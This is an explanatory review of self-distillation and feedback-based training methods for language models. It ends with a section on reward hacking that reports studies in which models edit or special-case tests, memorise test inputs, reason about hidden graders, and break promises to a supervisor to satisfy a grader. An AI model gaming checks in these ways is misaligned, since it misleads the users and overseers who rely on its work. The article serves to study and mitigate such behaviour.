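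This makes the test more useful in one respect, because it comes close to holding the information constant and changing only how training uses it. The solution came from the model itself, GRPO had the same kinds of attempts and scores to learn from, and neither method received outside explanations. GRPO compares the attempts' scores arithmetically, while SDPO has the model read a good attempt before it judges a bad one.

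After up to five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70 per cent across the five subjects and two models, and GRPO about 67. SDPO's answers were about a third as long on average. In chemistry, SDPO brought Olmo 3 7B to 80.0 per cent, compared with 56.7 for GRPO. But GRPO was about 3 points ahead in biology with both models, and also ahead on tool use with Olmo. A model can therefore learn more from the same scores when a copy of it reads a successful attempt, though not in every subject.

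### Learning from failures on a single problem

Written feedback should be most useful on problems the model can't yet solve, where GRPO has no success to reinforce. Hübotter and colleagues chose 19 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nine of which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts. They trained the model on one problem at a time, using the feedback on its failed attempts, and counted how many attempts it needed to find a solution.

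The paper compared SDPO with two alternatives that leave the weights unchanged. In one, the model made independent attempts, and in the other it worked in a long conversation that contained the feedback from its earlier attempts. The conversation and SDPO could use the same kind of feedback, but only SDPO moved it into the weights.

On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent attempts and 35.6 per cent for the conversation. Part of the difference between SDPO and the conversation may come from the context's limited length. The conversation filled the context after roughly a thousand attempts, and the software then deleted the oldest feedback, while SDPO could keep updating the weights.

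Reading the feedback once was rarely enough to solve these problems. On 15 of the 19, none of the programs the self-teacher wrote at the start of training was correct. Training on its probabilities still improved the model step by step. On one problem, SDPO found a solution after as few as 321 attempts, while neither alternative ever succeeded. The feedback let the model improve before its first success, which a pass/fail reward alone can't do.

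SDPO's gains varied across the 19 problems, however. It needed less than a tenth as many attempts as independent sampling on two of them, but it needed more on eight. The researchers also kept only problems that at least one of the three methods could solve, so the percentages don't describe hard problems in general.

### Cursor's hints

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already uses a version of this technique commercially. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company used short written hints to train its programming model. A single rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the final reward gives very little information about any one decision in it.

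Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, reads the error "Tool not found", and still finishes the task. One bad call among hundreds has almost no effect on the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning barely discourages it. The error message helps the model recover during that rollout, but the next rollout starts without it.

Cursor therefore goes back to the turn with the mistake and inserts a hint, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint in context, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training uses these probabilities as the teacher's and moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards them, for that turn only. SDPO has to infer from the feedback which part of an attempt went wrong, whereas Cursor's trainer has already located the mistake. The hint may contain no new information,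 since it can repeat something from much earlier in a long context.

Cursor used such written hints at particular points to correct many kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication with users. It also kept the ordinary reward for the whole rollout. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the rewards covered brevity and elegance as well as success. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the hints contributed to Composer 2.5, because Cursor also gave the model harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor had, and it published no comparison with and without the hints.

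## Do these gains hold on new problems, and can feedback be used in other ways?

SDPO's main coding evaluation reused the training problems, although Hübotter and colleagues hid half of each problem's test cases during training. This catches programs written to pass particular test cases, but it doesn't show whether the model can solve new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues therefore trained on half of the LiveCodeBench problems and evaluated on the other half.

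### New programming problems

They trained three models for 200 steps with each method and repeated every run four times. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column covers problems from the training set, scored on test cases not used in training.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
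| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the training problems, but this didn't help with new ones. The models trained with SDPO also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than those trained with GRPO, which suggests they had memorised solutions. Even on the training problems, SDPO's lead depended on when training stopped. SDPO was ahead for all three models after 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160.

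The original test has 131 problems, so each half has only about 65, and most of the changes on new problems amount to three problems or fewer. But Olmo's loss is larger than that, and GRPO did better than SDPO on all three models. A bigger training set would be harder to memorise and might help SDPO. The replication doesn't cast doubt on the experiment in which SDPO worked on one hard problem at a time, since the aim there was to solve that problem.

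### New subjects

Adhinarta and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on four sciences and on choosing software tools. As in the original experiments, the self-teacher read a successful attempt by the same model. On new questions from the subject it had trained on, the model's average score rose from 49.6 per cent to 66.1 with SDPO and 67.0 with GRPO. SDPO was well ahead in chemistry and GRPO in tool use.

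The two methods differed much more on the four subjects that the model had not trained on. The table gives the average change in accuracy on those subjects, in percentage points.

| Trained on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

In the worst case, SDPO training on physics cut accuracy on tool use from 57.9 to 12.5 per cent, though the runs varied widely. Developers usually train on a mixture of subjects, which might prevent some of this damage.

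### A self-teacher that barely used the solution

On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) is a related method in which the self-teacher reads a worked solution from a dataset. In the original experiments, the self-teacher also ran in Qwen3's thinking mode, which makes the model reason at length before it answers, while the student ran with thinking off. Either the worked solution or the thinking mode could therefore have produced the gains.

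Adhinarta and colleagues varied them separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy (%) on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. Before training, the model scored 19.3%.

| What the self-teacher read | Self-teacher thinking | Self-teacher not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

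Nearly all the improvement came from the thinking mode. Giving the self-teacher the correct solution helped no more than giving it an irrelevant one, and giving it no solution worked best. The students had learned to reason at length even with thinking switched off, and some of their answers contained a stray marker for the end of a thinking block. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, a thinking self-teacher did work better with a solution than without one, but a solution to a different problem worked slightly better than the correct one.

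*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) uses a similar control, a self-teacher without access to the solution. Adhinarta and colleagues list it among several studies that attribute OPSD's gains to the thinking mode.

### Does the update point the right way?

Self-distillation would improve a model in the same way as reinforcement learning if the self-teacher were ideal. For answers scored 0 or 1, an ideal teacher is

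π*(y) = π(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where β sets how far the teacher departs from the model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every right answer becomes more likely by the same factor. Suppose a model is right 10 per cent of the time and exp(1/β) is 9. Right answers then have a total weight of 0.9, the same as wrong ones, so the teacher is right half the time. It keeps the model's proportions of long and short answers, or hesitant and confident ones, among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

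Training towards this teacher weights each answer by log(π*/π), which equals R/β − log Z. The log Z term is the same for every answer, so it acts only as a baseline. The R/β term is the reward multiplied by a constant, which gives the policy gradient. A real self-teacher that is given a solution may also assign higher probability to shorter or more confident answers, and the update then pushes the model towards those as well.

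Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by comparing the direction of each method's update with the policy gradient on problems kept out of training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. If the similarity is positive, a small enough step in the update's direction raises the expected reward on those problems. The table gives the results for programming.

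| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.42 | +0.06 |

In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD on Qwen models had negative similarity, and the results on Olmo were too noisy to interpret. The self-distillation updates were nearly identical from run to run, much more consistent than GRPO's, so averaging over more attempts would not correct their direction.

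This is good evidence that the self-teachers were not ideal, but the test applies only to a small first step, so it is a weaker predictor of how a whole training run will turn out. OPSD with a thinking self-teacher greatly improved accuracy despite a negative similarity, and SDPO made Olmo much worse despite a slightly positive one.

### Why a well-informed self-teacher can mislead

A model that has read the solution has little need to check its work, but the student hasn't read it and still needs to. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used self-teachers that had read worked solutions to train five models that reason at length. Average accuracy on competition mathematics fell for all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

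Showing the teacher a worked solution made the student less accurate, at least in tests with Qwen3-1.7B. Learning from a larger model that saw only the problem raised the student's accuracy from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent. When the larger model also read a worked solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0 per cent. When a model was its own teacher, showing it only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

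Kaur and colleagues traced the damage to words such as "wait" and "but", which often come just before a model reconsiders. Distillation from a teacher that had the solution made these words less likely, whereas ordinary distillation made them more likely. The trained models did at least as well as before when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but they gained less from longer limits. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* warns that suppressing these expressions of doubt may also lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

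Students can copy references to text they can't see. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only the question wrote phrases like "the given solution".

A self-teacher can also succeed on every attempt and still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the model writes a string of zeros and ones and succeeds if all the digits match. If the student writes three random digits, it succeeds a quarter of the time. The self-teacher is given the student's last digit and writes it in every position, so it always succeeds. But that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so over many attempts the self-teacher writes 0 and 1 equally often at every position, which is what the student already does.

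### Finding the mistake

Even when the self-teacher has useful information, its probabilities may not reflect it. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and had other models mark the mistakes. When the self-teacher had a worked solution in its prompt, its predictions shifted hardly more at the first mistake than in correct passages of the same answer. Its probabilities also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same problem.

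Their explanation is that finding a mistake takes reasoning, because the answer has to be compared with the solution step by step, while a self-teacher only computes probabilities for existing text. The researchers therefore had a model first write a critique that quoted each faulty sentence and explained the fault. They then replaced the solution in the self-teacher's prompt with this critique.

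The table shows how strongly Qwen3-1.7B reacted at the first mistake, in standard deviations above its reaction to correct passages.

| Self-teacher's prompt | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |

GPT-5.2 had read the same worked solution as the self-teacher, so the critique's advantage came from the comparison GPT-5.2 had already made. Qwen's own critiques helped much less, because the small model pointed to or near a real mistake in only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

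A critique may also reduce the problem with backtracking. After a mistake in a logic puzzle, the self-teacher's top choice was a word such as "Wait" for 23.9 per cent of tokens when the prompt included GPT-5.2's critique, compared with 4.9 per cent when it included the worked solution. But Maniparambil and colleagues report only initial training results, so most of their evidence concerns the quality of the signal.

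### Worked solutions and written criticism

Most of the evidence against self-distillation comes from experiments that showed the self-teacher a solution. OPSD and the experiments by Kaur and colleagues used worked solutions or final answers, and the science tests used successful attempts. SDPO's programming test combined successful attempts with error messages. None used detailed criticism like that in the experiments by Song and colleagues, whose methods improved first attempts on new puzzles of the same kind.

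Written criticism can also fail. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had another model write a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one for each attempt at a mathematics problem. They scored each token by how much more likely it was with the helpful explanation than with the wrong one. A right attempt outscored a wrong one only 50.5 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Five ways of using these scores in training gave 24 to 34 per cent accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2 per cent for GRPO.

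The same check gave a much better result for SDPO on biology questions, where the self-teacher read the correct answer. Right attempts outscored wrong ones 81 to 92 per cent of the time, and accuracy on new questions improved. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues recommend running this check before training on such scores. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the harm to the kind of information used, not to self-distillation itself, and notes that the same information can hurt thinking models but help other models.

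### Replies and repairs

Results on tasks with many steps are more encouraging. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested 16 kinds of extra information on simulated household chores, everyday apps and customer service. Records of successful attempts by stronger models usually helped most. Among shorter hints, the best usually combined an analysis of mistakes with reusable strategies. Qwen3-4B improved on all three benchmarks even when it wrote its own hints from a successful attempt. Adding self-distillation to GRPO could also beat GRPO alone. The study's thinking model benefited less reliably.

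Zou and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which information would help. How much the information improved the self-teacher's performance was a poor predictor, because the self-teacher could copy an answer. A more consistent predictor was whether the information lowered the probability of the student's tokens more at the student's mistakes than at comparable steps. This was positively related to the results in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though only weakly in some.

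Other fixes limit what the student copies. *PreSO* (2026) replaces full solutions with short hints and keeps only the changes in the model's internal activity that recur across similar problems. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves the student towards the self-teacher where the student is confident and away from it where the student is unsure, to preserve exploration. It also keeps the reward for a correct answer. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 37.7 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.8 with GRPO and 23.6 with either OPSD or SDPO. It had scored 23.5 before training.

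### Distributional DAgger

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, identify a fault in how SDPO follows its self-teacher. A small step towards the self-teacher can make the student worse, even if the self-teacher is better on average.

Suppose there are three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. For each answer, an idealised small SDPO step takes the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the student's, raises it to a small power, here 0.1, and multiplies the student's probability by the result. It then rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1.

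| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.300 |
| Self-teacher | 40% | 4% | 56% | 0.420 |
| Student after an SDPO step | 12.2% | 33.9% | 53.9% | 0.292 |
| Student moved a tenth of the way to the self-teacher | 13.0% | 36.4% | 50.6% | 0.312 |

The self-teacher gives the mediocre answer a tenth of the probability that the student gives it, so the SDPO step sharply reduces the student's probability for that answer. Much of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, and the average reward falls. In this example, repeated steps towards a fixed self-teacher would eventually bring the average reward to 0.420, but SDPO's self-teacher usually changes during training.

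The proposed method, DistIL, adapts DAgger, an older technique in which an expert advises a learner on the situations the learner gets into. DistIL trains the student to predict what the self-teacher would write next, which moves the student's probabilities directly towards the self-teacher's, as in the last row. It also attributes later disagreements with the self-teacher partly to earlier tokens.

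On new science questions from the subjects used in training, DistIL averaged 76.1 per cent with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for the better of two versions of GRPO. In programming, DistIL scored 48.2 per cent and SDPO 46.7, but this test followed SDPO's set-up, so it doesn't show whether the gains hold on new problems. In another test, the methods trained on 738 very hard mathematics problems with worked solutions. GRPO learned nothing from these problems because it never found a right answer. On AIME 2025, a separate set of problems, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.4 with Qwen3-8B.

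### Hints in the prompt, corrected in the update

Extra information can also help a model find right answers while training still maximises expected reward. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds the opening of a worked solution to the prompt when a problem is too hard for the model. The model then succeeds often enough for it to learn through GRPO. But it will not have the hint later, so ordinary GRPO would train it for a different task.

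The method corrects for this by weighting each answer by

π(answer | problem) / π(answer | problem and hint)

Suppose the model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts without the hint and 50 per cent with it. The average weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a success and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a failure. A hundred attempts with the hint, 50 of them successful, then count as 50 × 0.02 = 1 success and 50 × 1.98 = 99 failures, as they would without it, so the expected reward is still that of the original problem. But a group of 16 attempts with the hint almost always includes a success, compared with 15 per cent of groups without it.

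The weights also differ between successful answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 per cent with the hint and 0.4 per cent without it, its weight is 0.8. An answer that copies the hint might have a probability of 20 per cent with the hint and 0.01 per cent without it, giving it a weight of 0.0005. The update therefore favours solutions that the model could have found without the hint.

Song and colleagues had abandoned a similar correction because the two probabilities of a whole answer differed by enormous factors. Off-Context GRPO chooses from five hints, using the shortest one that produces at least one success in eight attempts. It then applies the ratio of the two probabilities one token at a time and limits its effect. In practice, the method therefore only approximates the exact formula.

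The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 595 problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. The table shows average first-attempt accuracy (in per cent) on three other sets of mathematics problems. POPE also uses hints but does not correct for them.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 26.8 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 billion | 22.0 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
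| 1.5 billion | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

These gains hold on new problems with no hint in the prompt, but they are modest, and the results for the two smaller models come from single runs. Most of the improvement over GRPO at 7 billion parameters came from the hints, since POPE achieved it too. The correction added 1.2 to 1.5 points at each model size.

### Written feedback for the grader

Another option is to give the written feedback to the grader, so that the policy still receives only a number. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on tasks that software can't check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce.

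A copy of the model being trained did the routine grading. Training the model with GRPO on these grades worked until the model learned to raise its scores without improving its writing. The expert then wrote criticism of some new answers, the researchers used the criticism to improve the grader, and training continued.

The researchers compared each grader with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. The table shows how much of the improvement from direct training each grader achieved and, in brackets, how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

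| Grader | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not taught by the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Given marking guidelines based on the expert's feedback | 35% (50) | 35% (30) |
| Trained on the expert's written feedback | 80% (20) to 100% (3) | 100% (10) |

To test whether the expert's comments mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as for the version that reached 100 per cent. The policy learned to exploit this grader within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, given the same amount of data.

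Written feedback therefore improved the policy by making the reward, a single number per answer, a better measure of quality. GEPA-style prompt rewriting, which put the lessons in the policy's prompt instead, achieved none of the possible improvement on stories and 25 per cent of it on experiment plans. But the study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a human expert's feedback might be less consistent than a model's.

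## What are the risks of letting a model see how it is scored?

Feedback in the prompt can help a model learn, but it also shows the model what the grader checks, and graders make mistakes. The model may then pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer might therefore hide the reward, even if the model learns less as a result.

The danger depends on what the model sees and how it responds. It may see a criterion, such as a set of software tests, that shows how the grader will judge an answer, or a score that shows how the grader judged an earlier one. A model can read either and still aim only to do the task well, without caring about the score in the sense of choosing it over the task.

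### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default. Like Ringer, he starts from the fact that reward changes the weights, and he adds that it strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action. Suppose a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin. It is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so training strengthens its responses to those. The robot may later work out that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. But it has never earned reward by pursuing the button, so it has no learned reason to seize it.

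Turner describes one way a reward optimizer could arise. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the eating. An agent that already acts partly for reward will therefore do so more over time. A visible score would give a model many more occasions to think about reward just before receiving it, though Turner was not writing about scores in prompts.

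One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. He adds that if reward comes only when the task is done, selecting for reward equally selects for doing the task. This reply is weaker when the grader makes mistakes, because a policy that follows the grader will then outscore one that follows the task. A critic who partly agreed with the essay commented that gradient descent is typically used to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

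Turner also says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pre-trained language model. This gap is important because pre-training text includes discussion of rewards, graders and exams. The model can therefore have thoughts about reward even if nobody shows it a score, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts.

### Visible tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured in *ImpossibleBench* how readily models exploit a criterion they can see. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On real software problems, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when one test expected a wrong value, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test's input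 or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, partly because a model can hardly produce a wrong value it has never seen. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had stopped trying to pass. Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the unaltered problems. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, but they could still cheat in other ways.

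*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) also found that visible tests helped models write correct programs. With all the tests in the prompt, models solved between 213 and 230 problems that they had failed without them. When the prompt also told them not to use the tests, they solved between 211 and 227 such problems. Telling a model to ignore a criterion evidently doesn't have the same effect as hiding it.

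Other instructions worked better. On a set of shorter programming problems, Zhong and colleagues lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent by telling it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the software problems with contradictory tests, giving models a way to flag the task for a human lowered the rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Reporting failed tests to the models and allowing more tries raised honest success from 80 to 83 per cent on average, but also raised cheating from 33 to 38 per cent.

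*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 larger projects, from a small file parser to an operating system. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in project size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

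Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. But an agent that honestly tried to build a large system and failed to make its parts fit together would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill caused some of the gap.

### Visible scores

In an early experiment on scores in context, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both the author and the judge of college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and marked it out of ten, and the author revised it. People then marked the essays using the same guidelines. The judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old.

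The weights never changed, so training can't have given the author a new goal during the experiment. The author may not have caused the problem either. When a fresh copy of the judge marked each essay without seeing the conversation, its marks stayed close to the human ones, so the original judge's leniency came more from the conversation than from the essays. The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the conversation. For this problem, the evidence favours hiding the conversation from the judge more than hiding the score from the author.

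### Hiding the grader doesn't stop reward hacking

A policy can learn to exploit a grader without knowing anything about it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. A grading model checked each answer against a list of criteria that the policy never saw. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models check whether the answers met criteria that the grader had newly credited.

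With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three models rejected during training rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. This fits Turner's account, since the updates could reinforce whatever earned credit without the policy representing the grader. Hiding the criteria therefore gave little protection, and improving the grader helped much more.

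Mahmoud and colleagues also used visible criteria to monitor training. At intervals, they put the criteria in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria. A shrinking difference meant that the policy had learned to answer as if it could read them. In each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger models' scores. With the weak grader, it stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could therefore keep the criteria out of training and still use them to decide when to stop.

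Capable models can also infer that someone is grading them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning increasingly discussed how a task might be scored or monitored, even when the task didn't mention this. On one coding task, it considered whether "hidden tests" would catch its workaround. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which it remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because discussion of oversight also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

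These figures count only what a model writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. A model can therefore still be aware that it is being scored when the score is kept out of its context.

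### Do models care about the score?

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests o3 checkpoints on a deliberately simple conflict, in which the prompt asks for an even number but a field labelled "reward" hints that an odd number will earn more. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did not exploit the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the label's meaning and not merely to a conspicuous hint. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

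The prompt is so odd that a model might reasonably take the field for its real instructions. The released version of o3, which had gone through safety training, followed the hint less. The experiment also doesn't show why the checkpoints followed it. A model might value reward for itself or pursue it as a means to some other goal, and the post concludes that its tests can't distinguish the two.

Ideas about reward can also come from ordinary training text. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated one set of documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing it as never doing this. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. After further pre-training on the first set, the largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent on tasks that gave it an incentive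 to exaggerate or mislead. The second set lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. Reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after the first set. It also rose after the second, to 2.2 per cent, which was less expected, though some of those documents described serving users as the best way to earn reward.

Standard later training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as overwriting the code that runs the tests, though smaller effects sometimes remained. The documents also totaled roughly 90 to 150 million tokens and described Claude itself. A model trained on them may have acted as they described, rather than learning what a grader rewards and pursuing it.

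Højmark and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. Their documents described what different authorities prefer, but not how models behave. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and another copy read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

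| o3 checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same trend appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the original model.

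This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model seek a high score, and it seems to conflict with Turner's expectation. If o3's training followed the standard design, its rewards were never in its context, yet its behavior became more sensitive to its beliefs about them. However, the o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training a model on documents can change more than the intended belief.

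When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, every checkpoint again leaned towards the grader, but the late one no longer leaned more than the early one. They think the late model reasoned more about the test's purpose. With GPT-5.5, adding one line to the prompt could reverse the result. In one arrangement, the model favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over leadership by 19 without the line, but went slightly against the grader with it. Showing a model the criterion can thus lead it to behave well because the prompt looks like a test.

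None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained with and without visible scores. They show that hiding the score doesn't prevent reward-seeking, but not whether revealing it would make reward-seeking worse.

### Changing the prompt before the update

Some researchers now try to reduce reward hacking by putting more in the prompt. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, recontextualization. A model answers under one instruction, and training then updates its weights as if it had answered under another. For example, the model answers after reading "be honest to the user", and the grader scores the answers as usual. Before the update, software replaces the instruction with "lie to the user".

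If an answer is honest, the update teaches the model to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie. If the grader misses a lie and gives it a high score, the update trains the model to lie when the prompt asks for it, which should make the model less likely to lie when the prompt doesn't. Methods that train a model on answers written with hints or critiques also change the prompt between the attempt and the update, but they do so to teach problem solving.

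The researchers tested the method on four kinds of misbehaviour: exploiting a crude marking rule, passing a faulty programming test, evading a lie detector, and flattering users. It reduced all four compared with standard training. Only the lie-detector experiment used GRPO. In the others, the researchers fine-tuned a model on its own highest-scoring answers. The results depended heavily on the direction of the change. When the researchers encouraged misbehaviour while the model was answering and removed the encouragement for the update, the model learned to hack its reward even with a grader that made no mistakes.

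Recontextualization can make results worse when the grader is already good. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, standard training left 4.4 per cent of answers deceptive and recontextualization left 6.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Recontextualization also scored lower on the researchers' measure of true quality (1.71 compared with 1.90). In the flattery experiment, it lowered accuracy on a test of following precise instructions by about two points relative to standard training. This is a natural side effect of training a model on answers that don't do what the prompt asks. The researchers had not tested whether the benefit lasts through long training runs.

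### A safer motive for reward hacking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately making a model care about its score. It argues that if training with a flawed grader is going to strengthen some motive for reward hacking, developers should choose a mild one in advance. They would give the model a limited desire to score well on the current task, alongside its desire to do what users intend. This limited desire is the "spillway", named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Once the model was in use, developers would tell it that it would get full marks whatever it did. With the desire to score well satisfied, only the desire to do what users intend should affect its behaviour.

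A score that is always 1 carries no information about the answer, and is in the prompt only to remove a reason to cheat. Redwood Research lists several ways this plan could fail. The desire for score might displace the better motive during training. The model might hack from habit, in which case promising it full marks would change nothing. It might also have learned to work hard only for marks, and so make less effort once it has them.

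*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents describing an assistant with a spillway motivation, then on 200 examples of it reasoning that it wanted the score and cheating to get it. They then ran GRPO on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test, so that only cheating earned a reward. They compared this with inoculation prompting, which asks for reward hacking during training so that the model will associate the hacking with the request. The table shows how often the models later cheated on new problems when the prompt no longer encouraged it.

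| Training | Reward hacking on new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | about 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | about 100% |
| Best general request to hack | about 50% |
| Request that named the method of hacking | about 0% |

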